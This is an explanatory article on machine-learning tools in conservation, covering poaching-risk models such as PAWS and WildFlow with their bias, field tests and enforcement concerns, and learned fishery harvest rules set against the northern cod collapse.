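The model divides a park into cells measuring one kilometre by one kilometre, and time into three-month periods. For each cell, it receives about 20 inputs, including slope, forest cover, animal density, and the distance to rivers, roads, villages and patrol posts. It also receives the distance that rangers patrolled there in the previous period, because earlier patrols may have put poachers off. The label is 1 if rangers found a snare, cartridge or other sign of poaching in that cell and period, and 0 if they patrolled it and found nothing.

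Few labels are 1, as the counts that Xu, Gholami and colleagues give for six years of records show:

| Park | Records | Records with poaching | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Uganda | 18,254 | 2,602 | 14.3% |
| Queen Elizabeth, Uganda | 19,864 | 937 | 4.7% |
| Srepok, Cambodia | 43,269 | 155 | 0.36% |

Some parks have 18 years of records, but the older ones are less useful because the number of rangers, the price of ivory and the extent of logging all change. The team therefore trained each model on three years of data and tested it on the fourth. It also cannot simply pool data from several parks, because poaching patterns differ too much between them.

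The two labels also differ in reliability. Finding a snare proves that somebody set one, but an empty record may mean only that the rangers missed it. Suppose 20 percent of cells contain snares, and a light patrol finds them in one in five of those cells, while a heavy patrol finds them in four in five. If a patrol finds nothing, the chance that the cell has snares falls from 20 percent to 17 percent after a light patrol and to 5 percent after a heavy one. A model that treats both records as 0 ignores that difference.

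### How patrols shape the next prediction

The error can grow when rangers follow the model's advice. Suppose two areas hold 20 snares each. Heavy patrols find 80 percent of the snares in the first area and light patrols find 20 percent in the second, so the records show 16 snares against 4. A naive model rates the first area four times as risky, and the manager moves more rangers there. Poachers replace the snares by the next season, when patrols find 90 percent in the first area and 10 percent in the second. The records now show 18 snares against 2, so the first area appears nine times as risky, although both areas still hold 20 snares each.

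This is observation bias with a feedback loop, since each prediction affects where the next records come from. Collecting more records doesn't correct it. A manager who looks only at the snares found will think the model is improving, because the total stays at 20 while patrols become more concentrated and the predictions match the finds more closely.

If the manager knew the detection rates, they could correct the counts by dividing by those rates. In the first season, 16 divided by 0.8 and 4 divided by 0.2 both give 20. But the rates are usually unknown, and errors in them distort the estimates most where patrols are light. If the manager believed that light patrols found 40 percent of snares, the estimate for the second area would drop to 10. One way to measure the rate is to hide imitation snares and count how many a patrol finds.

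### Correcting for patrol effort

PAWS deals with unreliable empty records by training up to 20 versions of the model on different selections of the data. Each version drops the empty records from cells where rangers patrolled less than a certain distance, but keeps every find. With a three-kilometre threshold, for example, a version drops the record of a one-kilometre patrol if it is empty but keeps it if the patrol found a snare. The program then weights the versions by how well they predict records held back from training.

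Xu, Gholami and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a cell where rangers found poaching above one where they found none. Random guessing scores 50 percent. In Murchison Falls, this filtering raised the decision-tree model's average score from 60 to 70 percent. Both scores are modest. The test records, like the training records, leave out snares that rangers missed, so the scores measure how well the model predicts where rangers find poaching, which is not quite the same as where poaching happens.

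WildFlow, the newer model by Kong and colleagues, separates whether poaching occurs from whether rangers detect it. It uses the kind of occupancy model that ecologists use for camera traps, with poaching in place of the species and patrol visits in place of the weekly surveys. The chance of detection can differ between visits, depending on the terrain and how far the rangers walk. If poaching occurs in a cell with a probability of 30 percent, and each of two visits has a 20 percent chance of detecting it, rangers should find something in about 11 percent of months. The model therefore treats a month with no finds as weak evidence against poaching.

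WildFlow averaged 0.411 for Murchison Falls on a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.384 for the best alternative. For Queen Elizabeth, it averaged 0.205 against 0.186. Removing the detection part lowered its score in every test year at Murchison Falls, in one case from 0.473 to 0.350. These results support correcting for patrol effort more strongly than they support the elaborate neural network, since a simple linear model with the same correction was the best alternative at Queen Elizabeth and often came close elsewhere. All the tests used old records from the parts of the parks where rangers had found the most poaching, so they provide little evidence about the neglected parts.

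### Uncertainty and exploration

The corrected estimates in the two-area example are both 20, but the estimate for the lightly patrolled area is less certain. By chance, light patrols that find 20 percent of snares on average will often find 2 to 6 of the 20, which gives estimates from 10 to 30. Heavy patrols will often find 14 to 18, which gives estimates from about 18 to 23. A manager who sees only the two estimates of 20 misses this difference.

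Xu, Gholami and colleagues added it to PAWS with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction a measure of uncertainty, which is larger where the training data include few similar cases. Their route planner reduces a cell's value as the uncertainty grows:

$$U = g - \beta\,g\,\nu$$

Here *g* is the predicted chance of finding poaching, ν is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the planner's caution. With β at 1, a cell with a 30 percent chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.27, while a cell with a 35 percent chance and an uncertainty of 0.6 scores 0.14, so the rangers go to the first cell.

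The paper's abstract reports that this method increases snare detection by an average of 30 percent, but the researchers calculated that figure rather than measuring it on patrols. They scored both the cautious plans and the ordinary ones with the formula above, which the cautious plans maximise, so the cautious plans were bound to do at least as well. The method also sends fewer patrols to the places where the model's predictions are least certain, so records from those places remain sparse.

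Exploration does the reverse and spends some effort on uncertain places in order to learn about them. Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2020), in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, first planned patrols purely to gather data. Conservation staff objected that rangers couldn't afford them while poachers were at work. The team then designed a method called LIZARD, which looks for snares and information on the same patrols. It starts from a standard formula that adds a bonus to each area's record of finds:

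$$\text{score} = \text{average finds} + \sqrt{\frac{3 \ln t}{2n}}$$

Here *t* is the number of days so far and *n* the number of visits to the area. Suppose after 100 days rangers have found snares on 30 percent of 60 visits to one area and on 10 percent of 20 visits to another. The scores are 0.64 and 0.69, so the rangers go to the second area next. Its bonus shrinks as they visit it more, so if they keep finding little there, the first area will have the higher score again. LIZARD speeds up the learning by assuming that areas with similar terrain and wildlife have similar amounts of poaching, so a visit to one riverbank also gives some information about others.

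In simulations based on Srepok's records, with 25 areas and one team, LIZARD took no more than 500 days to close 93 percent of the gap between a fixed plan based on past records and the best possible plan. With 100 areas and ten teams, it closed 72 percent. The simulated poachers did not react to the patrols, which makes learning easier than it would be in a real park. *Randomized hotspot strategy is effective in countering bushmeat poaching by snaring*, a Kenyan study that also used simulations, found that mixing known hotspots with searches for new ones worked better than clearing sites one after another. A park could use a simple version of this mix without an algorithm, for example by reserving one patrol day in five for lightly patrolled cells chosen at random.

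### The field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

In the first field test, rangers went to two seldom-patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park that the model rated as hotspots. Rangers there later spent eight months visiting 27 areas that the model rated as high or low risk, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). Xu, Gholami and colleagues consider the first test inconclusive because it had no control group. They then ran larger tests in two other parks.

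In Murchison Falls, the researchers chose two-by-two-kilometre blocks that rangers had seldom patrolled, so that the model could not score well just by repeating the rangers' habits. They sorted the blocks into high, medium and low predicted risk. In Srepok, they used three-by-three-kilometre blocks and excluded the more heavily patrolled half. They then picked five blocks from each of three bands of predicted risk, following the park manager's criteria, such as closeness to roads. The rangers in both parks did not know how the model had rated each block.

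The table combines the results of both Murchison Falls trials (November 2017 to March 2018) and shows the results of the first Srepok trial (December 2018 to January 2019).

| Predicted risk | Murchison Falls: patrolled cells with poaching | Kilometres per cell | Srepok: patrolled cells with poaching | Kilometres per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23 of 54 (43%) | 5.0 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 2.5 |
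| Medium | 12 of 55 (22%) | 2.1 | 5 of 40 (13%) | 2.8 |
| Low | 3 of 23 (13%) | 2.5 | 0 of 36 | 2.3 |

The Srepok result is the stronger of the two because the rangers covered about the same distance per cell in all three groups. A second trial there in February and March 2019 gave a similar result, with poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and none of the low-risk cells.

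In Murchison Falls, the rangers walked about twice as far in each high-risk cell, and longer searches find more. Per 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in about nine high-risk cells, ten medium-risk cells and five low-risk cells. This measure slightly disadvantages the high-risk group, because a cell counts once however many snares it holds, but it leaves little evidence that the model could tell high risk from medium. Xu, Gholami and colleagues see the extra walking as a sign that the rangers already sensed where the risk was high. If so, the model's predictions matched the rangers' judgement but may not have added much to it. The rangers may also have stayed longer where they found a snare.

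Finding no poaching in 36 low-risk cells does not show that there was none. Even if patrols like these found poaching in 8 percent of such cells, they would find none in 36 cells about one time in 20. Xu, Gholami and colleagues suggest that rangers can confidently spend less time in low-risk areas. Following that advice in every low-risk area would restart the feedback loop, so a park should keep some patrols there.

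In the first month at Srepok, the rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. The test sent them to places they seldom searched, where old snares may have built up. Xu, Gholami and colleagues had themselves criticised the first Queen Elizabeth test for comparing its finds with past averages, because this can't separate the model's contribution from other changes in a park.

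The tests evaluated the risk predictions but did not compare patrols planned with PAWS against patrols that managers planned as usual. They also did not count animals, so nobody knows whether more antelope or wild cattle survived. A removed snare might never have caught anything, and a poacher can set another. A drop in the number of snares found could mean less poaching or bad predictions, and it is impossible to tell which from patrol records alone. In north-east China, rangers found 22 snares on a two-day test of a different prediction model, but only 7 on 34 later patrols. According to *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018), the rangers attributed the fall to a government crackdown on poaching.

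### Do patrols stop poachers or move them?

Since rangers find so few snares and catch so few poachers, patrols have to work mostly by deterrence. Xu, Perrault and colleagues looked for this effect in seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth and Murchison Falls. They modelled the chance of finding poaching in each cell from the cell's general attractiveness to poachers and from current and past patrol effort. Without current effort in the model, a drop in finds could just mean that rangers had searched less.

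More patrolling was associated with less poaching afterwards in every version of the analysis. In Queen Elizabeth National Park, an extra 1.4 kilometres of patrols in a cell over three months was associated with about 7 percent lower odds of finding poaching there in the next three months. Patrols that continued for a whole year had a larger effect. Earlier studies had found little evidence of deterrence, and one detected it in only one of the four protected areas it covered.

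In the same analysis, poaching became more likely in a cell after rangers had found more of it in neighbouring cells, which the researchers interpret as displacement. A local wave of poaching spreading across several cells could produce the same pattern. However, *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) reports that more patrolling of neighbouring cells was also associated with more poaching, which is more direct evidence of displacement.

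Displacement can make a failing strategy look successful. In the earlier example of two areas with 20 snares each, if heavy patrols cause poachers to move 10 snares from the first area to the second, rangers will find 8 of 10 snares in the first area and 6 of 30 in the second. The total found falls by 30 percent, from 20 to 14, but the park still contains 40 snares, and more of them are where rangers seldom go.

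### Use in 2025 and 2026

Xu, Gholami and colleagues expected PAWS to reach parks worldwide within a year through SMART, the software that rangers in hundreds of protected areas use to record their patrols. SMART's developers later offered a test version and described a trial visit to a reserve in Belize, where poachers use guns and illegal logging is common. The team had mostly tested PAWS on snares, so these were new problems for it.

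The accounts published since then describe prototypes and plans, with no results from routine use of PAWS. In *How can we … use machine learning to enhance anti-poaching measures?* (September 2025), the ecologist Charles Emogor, who works with Tambe, wrote that SMART was used in more than 1,000 protected areas but still had limited ability to turn patrol data into better routes. He also wrote that his own models were at an early stage. Kong and colleagues planned blind trials of WildFlow in Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park. They planned to keep patrol effort similar across the risk groups and to count snares per kilometre, which would remove the main weakness of the earlier Murchison Falls test. They would add the tool to SMART only if the trials succeeded.

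Uganda's wildlife authority has made another program, EarthRanger, its main tool. EarthRanger combines live data from animal collars, cameras, drones and rangers' phones. SMART and EarthRanger formed an alliance in 2025, and parks in more than 100 countries use one or the other, according to Mongabay (2025). Mongabay also reports falling threats and stable or growing carnivore populations around Kafue National Park in Zambia, where teams use these platforms, but that is not evidence about predictive models. In Kenya, the Zeitz Foundation was still exploring how to predict poaching from EarthRanger data in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

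The best recent field result comes from a method that needs no machine learning. In 1,200 square kilometres of Malaysian forest, Panthera, a wild cat charity, mapped the routes poachers prefer and tracked how long ago rangers had last patrolled each one. Pickles (2026) reports in *Catching needles in haystacks* that patrols' detection of active poaching incursions rose from 16 to 50 percent with the same number of teams. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Tracking the time since the last patrol also builds in some exploration, because a route's priority rises the longer it goes unpatrolled.

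### Who bears the enforcement

PAWS gives the same label to a farmer's snare and an ivory hunter's cartridge. In the two Ugandan parks, people hunt both for trade and to feed themselves, and most of the signs that rangers record are snares. Using a model to maximise the number of finds may therefore direct patrols towards people hunting for meat more often than towards ivory gangs. PAWS also uses distance to villages as an input. If rangers search the land beside one village more heavily, they will record more offences there, and a naive model will direct them back to it, even if people in the next village hunt just as much.

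The harm depends on how rangers treat the people they meet. Oluka and colleagues interviewed Charles Oyaka, a 20-year-old who lives near Murchison Falls. He says that rangers arrested him in December 2025 while he was grazing cattle on family land, and that they beat him. A court released him for lack of evidence. A local councillor said arrests had risen since the wildlife authority began using more surveillance technology. Taddeo Rusoke, a conservation scientist at Nkumba University in Uganda, argues that militarised protection destroys the trust that community programmes have built. Rosaleen Duffy, a professor at the University of Sheffield, warns that security forces could use conservation data to monitor civilians.

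These complaints concern EarthRanger and the rangers' conduct, not PAWS, and they don't show that a prediction sent anyone to Oyaka's village. But the same rangers would use a risk map, and a more accurate map would not prevent beatings. The authority replies that ivory poachers carry guns, that its staff and drones stay inside park boundaries, and that only people who commit crimes need worry. Oyaka's account, if true, contradicts the last two claims. The authority concedes that it has not explained the technology well enough to local people.

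Emogor, who grew up beside Cross River National Park, offers a different defence. He wants patrols to deter hunting before it happens, which would save animals and spare families the consequences of an arrest. He accepts that effective patrols would take meat and income from people who have few alternatives. His team has given 120 hunters GPS devices to record where they go and what they catch, partly to measure that loss and report it to policymakers. Rangers could use the same tracks to find the hunters, so the project depends on keeping the data from them.

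Xu, Bondi and colleagues say their work helps rangers without replacing their judgement, and argue that poachers could not exploit the algorithm without the patrol data. Kong and colleagues do not publish their risk maps, for security reasons. This also prevents villagers from checking whether a map singles them out, so an independent reviewer with access to both the maps and the arrest records would have to check for them.

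Managers can also limit the model's predictions to one kind of offence, according to SMART's account of the Belize visit. A park could train on signs of elephant poaching alone and leave snares for small game to community programmes. That would direct enforcement at the more serious crime, but it would give the model even fewer positive records to learn from, and Srepok had only 155 to begin with.

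## Setting harvest limits: the northern cod collapse and learned harvest rules

Catch records partly reflect where fishers look, just as patrol records partly reflect where rangers look. In the 1980s, Canada used catch records to help estimate how many northern cod were left off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, describe the fishery there as the largest cod fishery in the world. The estimates were too high, fleets caught too many fish, and on 2 July 1992 the government announced a moratorium that lasted 32 years. Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026) puts the job losses at 30,000. Nobody used machine learning, but the case shows how a wrong estimate can lead to a wrong decision.

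### How scientists estimated the stock

Each year, the government set a total allowable catch, the most that all fleets together could land. In the 1980s, it aimed for a catch of roughly a fifth of the fishable cod, so scientists had to estimate how many there were.

Scientists started with the age of the fish in the catch. If fishers had landed 900,000 cod that hatched in 1975, at least that many must have been alive before the fishing began. This method reconstructs the past fairly well but shows little about fish still in the sea. For recent years, scientists also needed data from research vessels that trawled on a fixed plan and the commercial catch rate, which is the weight of cod that trawlers landed per hour of fishing.

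The commercial catch rate is a good guide only if it falls in step with the stock. Skippers head for the densest shoals, and their equipment improves, so they can keep catching plenty of fish per hour while the total shrinks. A simple formula describes the problem:

$$\text{catch rate} = q\,N^{\beta}$$

Here *N* is the number of fish and *q* is a constant. If β is 1, halving the stock halves the catch rate. If β is 0.5, the stock has to fall to a quarter before the catch rate halves. A scientist who wrongly assumes that β is 1 would then estimate the stock at half its original size, which is twice the true number. If β is 0, the catch rate doesn't fall at all.

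In *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, Walters and Maguire (1996) count overoptimistic assessments, and the excessive catch limits that followed, among the lessons. Researchers dispute how much of the error came from commercial catch rates. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* re-estimates the historical stock, tests several forms of the relationship between catch rates and stock size, and cautions that the available data have not confirmed every supposed lesson.

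A different statistical mistake affected explanations of the collapse. According to Myers and Cadigan, assessors treated the survey's errors for each age of fish as independent. But a research vessel that misses a large shoal undercounts cod of many ages at once. A model that treats ten low counts as ten separate pieces of evidence will overstate the certainty that the fish have died. The assessors concluded that natural deaths had increased. Some officials suggested that sudden changes in water temperature were to blame, according to *The Collapse of the Northern Cod Fishery*, a law article. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) attributes the declines to fishing, because the share of cod that fishers killed rose as the stocks collapsed, and young cod had not died at unusually high rates in the relevant years.

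### What a doubled estimate does

Fisheries scientists often describe a stock with logistic growth, in which a population grows fastest at half the size its habitat can support:

$$\text{growth} = rX\left(1 - \frac{X}{K}\right)$$

*X* is the stock, *r* its maximum growth rate and *K* the largest stock the habitat can support. With *r* at 0.4 and *K* at 100, a stock of 50 grows by 10 a year (0.4 × 50 × 0.5). Taking 20 percent removes 10, so the stock stays at 50. A catch of 10 a year is the largest the stock can sustain.

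Suppose scientists estimate the stock at 100 when it is really 50. Under the same 20 percent rule, the fleet catches 20, and the stock falls to 40 in one year. The next year's catch depends on whether the estimate falls too.

| Year | Stock if the estimate is right | Stock if the estimate is always double the truth | Stock if the estimate stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
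| 2 | 50 | 34 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 29 | 18 |
| 4 | 50 | 26 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | 23 | 0 |

In the last column, the fleet lands 20 units every year for four years, twice what the stock can sustain. Because the landings stay constant, they don't reveal the decline. In the middle column, the catch falls each year and the stock continues to decline, but more slowly. The fleet is taking 40 percent of the real stock, which equals the maximum growth rate, so growth can't replace the catch at any stock size above zero.

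### What managers did with the uncertainty

The model's estimates were too high, and managers' decisions made the harm worse. The catch limit in 1988 was 266,000 tonnes. Scientists then cut their estimate of the stock sharply and calculated that a 1989 catch of about 125,000 tonnes would meet the government's own target, but the government set the limit at 235,000. In the example, this is like correcting the estimate from 100 to 50, getting advice to take 10, and allowing 19. The stock would still fall to 41 in a year, even though the estimate was now right.

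The earlier errors also made later cuts harder. Walters and Maguire note that optimistic long-term forecasts encourage fleets to expand beyond what the stock can support. The owners and crews then depend on a large catch. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), which argues that politics destroyed the fishery, reports that 83 percent of the province's fishermen had not finished secondary school, so many had few other job options. Chisholm, in a student report for Memorial University of Newfoundland, thinks the government's scientists were wrongly blamed, but that weaknesses in the science made it easier for others to promote economic and political policies that led to overfishing.

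Managers could also have allowed for the chance that the estimate was wrong. Suppose they take 10 percent of the estimated stock instead of 20. If the estimate is right, the stock settles at 75 and yields 7.5 units a year, a quarter less than the maximum. If the estimate is double the truth, the fleet takes 20 percent of the real stock and lands the full 10 units. Under the 20 percent rule, the long-run catch is 10 units a year if the estimate is right and zero if it is double the truth. If both cases are equally likely, the 10 percent rule averages 8.75 units a year and the 20 percent rule averages 5, so the lower rate is better even for someone who cares only about landings.

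### Learning a rule in a simulator

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind CAPTAIN, can also search for a harvest rule. The program chooses how much to catch from a simulated fish stock each year, and its reward is the size of the catch.

Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, began with a problem mathematicians had already solved. For a single stock with random growth, the best rule is constant escapement, which aims to leave the same number of fish in the sea each year. If the target is 50 and the stock is 60, the fleet takes 10. If the stock is 48, it takes none. Over 100 simulations, the rule their program learned earned about the same as the best one. It left slightly more fish than necessary, especially when stocks were large, a situation the program had rarely encountered in training.

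The team then applied the rule to records of Argentine hake, which declined markedly between 1986 and 2014. The rule would have set catches much lower than the real ones and eventually closed the fishery. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered. The test also used stock figures from assessments, which reconstruct past years with data that managers didn't have at the time. A program given Canada's cod estimates from the mid-1980s would have been working from the same wrong numbers as everyone else.

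Another of their simulations had no known best strategy. An ecosystem's environment gradually worsened toward a tipping point, beyond which the system would collapse and recovery would take far more effort than prevention. A fixed strategy spent just enough each year to cancel the worsening, but this kept the system so close to the tipping point that random variation eventually pushed most simulations past it. The learned strategy spent heavily near the tipping point and usually rescued systems that crossed it, abandoning the effort in only 3 of 100 simulations. It also cost more at first, and its rewards overtook those of the fixed strategy only after about 200 yearly steps, longer than governments usually plan for.

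### When the learned rule won

In *Pretty darn good control*, Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues (2023) compared learned rules with two simple ones: constant escapement and taking a constant share of the stock each year. They tuned both simple rules to each simulated ecosystem. Each simulation ran for 200 years but ended early, with a penalty, if a species fell to about a tenth or a twentieth of its usual size.

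| Simulated ecosystem | Result |
|---|---|
| One fished species, near a tipping point | The learned rule matched constant escapement, and a constant share did considerably worse |
| Three species, one of them fished | All the rules did about equally well |
| Three species, two of them fished | The learned rule did best, followed by a constant share |
| The same, with one fished species' growth rate halving over a century | The learned rule kept its lead |

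In the third and fourth ecosystems, a predator ate both of the fished species, and the predator was usually the species that neared extinction. The simple rules set the catch of each species from that species' numbers alone. The learned rule reduced fishing when the predator became scarce, which left it more prey. Taking a smaller constant share also protected the predator, but it reduced the catch considerably. The learned rule's advantage therefore came from responding to a species that nobody fished, and a manager would need good counts of that species to get the same benefit.

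The single-species rule stopped fishing below its target, as it should, but oddly allowed heavy fishing again at some very low stock levels. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suspect that, early in training, the program often encountered stocks that were about to collapse, where catching the last fish earned a higher reward than sparing them. Later simulations rarely returned to such low levels, so the program had little chance to correct this. Their penalty for near-extinction also shrank with time, from 10 units for a collapse in year 10 to 1 unit for a collapse in year 100. An agency would have to check a learned rule at very low stock levels, where a mistake would do the most harm.

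### A rule trained on the wrong ecosystem

Researchers often call these programs "model-free" because they don't themselves use equations for how fish grow. Like CAPTAIN, they still depend on a simulator whose equations may not match the real world.

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues randomly changed their ecosystem's parameters, with a typical change of up to 20 percent, and found that the learned rule kept its advantage over constant escapement. However, they retrained the program and retuned the simple rule after every change. The test therefore shows that the method works in many simulated ecosystems, but not whether a rule trained in one would work in another.

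Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the most direct warning on that question in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, a review by some of the same researchers. They write that programs trained in a single environment "rarely generalize to even small deviations from past experience". Such programs can depend on details as trivial as the length of a simulation or the units of measurement. One remedy is to train on many different simulators. Another is to have a second program alter the simulator in the ways most likely to make the first one fail. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues think learned rules will probably need training across many ecosystems before anyone can use them in real fisheries.

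The simulated managers also knew the exact size of every stock, which Canada's managers did not. Constant escapement, the rule that the program rediscovered, is dangerous without that knowledge. If the target is to leave 50 fish and the estimated stock is 100, the rule allows a catch of 50. If the real stock is only 50, that catch would take all of it. The 20 percent rule would take 20 percent of the estimate, or 20 fish. The best rule for a manager with perfect information can therefore be worse than a crude one when the estimate is badly wrong.

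### Simple rules against learned ones in Alberta's lakes

*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) included survey errors in a more realistic problem. Co-author Carl Walters had earlier drawn lessons from the cod collapse with Maguire. The paper models walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch in about 30 Alberta lakes under a special licence. In the simulation, each year has a 2.5 percent chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish. A survey measures the total weight of the stock with a random error of about 10 percent.

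The team compared five rules in 500 simulations of 1,000 years each. One was the Canadian government's default precautionary rule, which bans fishing when the stock is below 40 percent of a reference level, raises the fishing rate gradually as the stock grows from 40 to 80 percent, and keeps the rate constant above that. The scores below are comparable only within a column.

| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Large "trophy" fish |
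|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share, tuned | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Same shape as the default, tuned freely | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Learned, from total weight | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Learned, from total weight and average fish weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The learned rules did no better than simple rules with well-chosen settings, either in total catch or in keeping the catch steady. Several very different rules produced almost the same total catch, so an agency could pick the one that fishers understand best.

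The learned rule did about 30 percent better than the others when only fish older than ten years counted. It used the fish's average weight to detect when a large generation had arrived, let those fish grow, and then took up to about 75 percent of the stock in a short burst, often allowing no fishing between bursts. That may suit trophy anglers, but it would be hard on a town whose processing plant needs fish every week.

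The survey errors in this study were random and averaged out to zero. An estimate twice the true value would be off by ten times the typical error, so the program would almost never have encountered one. Canada's errors with the cod ran in the same direction year after year, and training on random errors doesn't prepare a rule for that.

### Treating each quota as a test

Adaptive management is one way to discover that a model is wrong. Managers predict what a decision will do under several rival models, carry it out, and give more weight to the models that predicted the result best. The United States has regulated duck hunting this way since 1995. *State-Dependent Resource Harvesting with Lagged Information about System States* describes four models of the mallard population. They differ on whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or partly replace them, and on how much crowding slows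 breeding. If two models start with equal weight and the next survey result is three times as probable under one of them, their weights become 75 and 25 percent.

Managers can learn more from some decisions than from others. Suppose the cod managers suspected that their stock was 50 instead of 100. With a quota of 20, a stock of 50 would fall to 40 and a stock of 100 would fall to 80. Both would fall by 20 percent, so a survey that measures only relative change couldn't distinguish them after a year. With a quota of 5, the smaller stock would rise by 10 percent and the larger one would fall by 5 percent. After three years, the smaller stock would be up 29 percent and the larger one down 10 percent, a difference that even a rough survey could probably detect. But the fleet would have to give up three quarters of its catch during the test. Managers usually learn only from the decisions they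 would have made anyway, which Chapman and colleagues call passive adaptive management.

The method also depends on having a good model among the candidates. The weights always add up to 100 percent, so if all the models are wrong, the least wrong one can still get nearly all the weight. Chapman and colleagues report that climate change is becoming a problem for the duck programme because its models leave climate out. For horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay, whose harvest affects migrating shorebirds, proposed plans considered only two models. On the Tallapoosa River in the United States, managers spent about a decade adjusting the flow from a dam, but their calculations included only three states of the river and four possible flows. Reinforcement learning could handle more states and actions, but the researchers don't expect it to easily solve the problem of changing conditions.

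### Trying a rule before using it

Management strategy evaluation tests a harvest rule in many simulated ecosystems before anyone applies it to a real one. *Heuristics for the sustainable harvest of wildlife in stochastic social-ecological systems* simulates the population, a survey with errors, the quota that the rule sets, and the hunters' actual catch, then checks whether the harvest was sustainable. It also varies the quota at random to represent pressure from interested groups, so analysts can see which rules still work when the quota departs from them.

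The earlier comparison of taking 10 or 20 percent of the cod, with a correct or a doubled estimate, is a tiny example of an evaluation. A full evaluation uses many more ecosystems and rules, but people still choose both, so it can't find a good rule that nobody has proposed. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a similar process in which the program itself proposes and tests a very large number of rules.

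A learned harvest rule was tested on models of a real fishery, Atlantic bluefin tuna. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), through which countries agree on catches, was comparing possible rules using 96 simulated versions of the fishery. Carruthers (2021), in *Training an A.I. CMP for Atlantic Bluefin Tuna*, trained two neural networks to estimate the weight of tuna in the eastern and western Atlantic from 57 inputs, such as recent catches and trends in abundance. He trained and checked them on 41,472 simulated histories, and their typical error was about 13 percent in the east and 18 percent in the west. His rule set each quota at a fixed share of the estimated weight.

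The neural-network rule allowed larger catches than conventional rules when the simulated tuna reproduced well and left more fish when they reproduced poorly. But Carruthers warned that the comparison might overstate the rule's performance, because the networks had trained on the same 96 versions of the simulated fishery used in the test. In some versions, for example, reproduction changes in year 10. No version covered a change in year 20, which could happen in a real fishery. He called for testing on a separate set of simulated fisheries. The neural-network rule is not among the four remaining rules listed in ICCAT's documents on the final stage of the bluefin process. ICCAT's *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna MSE* dates the start of the process to 2013, and the commission adopted a rule in 2022.

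### Agreeing on a rule in advance

In 1989, Canada's government had to choose between losing jobs immediately and losing fish later. Supporters of harvest rules want to settle that choice in advance, before anyone knows whose catch the next survey will reduce. A minister who wants a larger quota must then break a public rule instead of making an ordinary yearly decision. ICCAT has adopted such rules for albacore, bluefin tuna and swordfish, and its 2024 swordfish decision fixed the catch limit for three years. Global Seafood Alliance's *Catch & Culture Review* argues that these rules replace "ad-hoc or politically driven responses", and INFOFISH's *How Harvest Strategies Are Revolutionising Fisheries Management* (2024) adds that they reduce contentious yearly negotiations. Both articles promote the approach, so comparing what happened to stocks under agreed rules and under yearly decisions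 would provide stronger evidence.

The cod case also shows a limit of harvest rules. Canada already had a target of catching about a fifth of the stock, and meeting it would still have depleted the cod because the stock estimates were double the true size. A rule limits political pressure only when the estimate is turned into a quota. Evaluators therefore need to test rules against surveys that err in the same direction for years, as well as against random errors.

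Conditions can also change after everyone has agreed on a rule. Collie, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity*, found that a rule that changes with a stock's productivity does better when managers can detect the change and adjust fishing quickly. A fixed rule does better when the signal of that change is weak compared with ordinary yearly variation, or when assessments lag. ICCAT's scientists check every year for exceptional circumstances that the albacore rule doesn't cover. Defining these too loosely will bring back the yearly argument over catch limits, while defining them too narrowly will keep the rule in use in an ecosystem nobody tested it for.

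Many agreed rules limit how fast a quota can change, because fishing businesses need some stability. The bluefin rule that Carruthers tested could cut a quota by at most 35 percent at a time. With that limit and yearly decisions, Canada would have needed two years to cut its cod quota from 266,000 tonnes to below 125,000. The rule could also raise a quota by at most 25 percent at a time. Canada raised the northern cod quota from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Two yearly increases of 25 percent would have brought it to about 28,000.

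Managers are also sometimes right to depart from a model's advice. Chapman and colleagues argue that they often do so because the model leaves out something that matters, such as a social cost. They also ask who would be responsible for a bad result if a program had found the rule by trial and error. A program that kept learning after people agreed to a rule would make this problem worse, because the rule in use would no longer be the one they had accepted. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues add that conventional evaluations leave out some Indigenous practices, such as rotating harvests between places.

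Canada's estimates for northern cod are still uncertain. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) puts the spawning stock at 2.3 times the limit that marks serious depletion, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 3.7 times, and estimates a 70 percent chance that the stock is in its "healthy zone". Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, wants more caution, and notes that the official projection gives the stock at least a 60 percent chance of staying in that zone under the new quota. The chance of it dropping out could therefore be as high as 40 percent.

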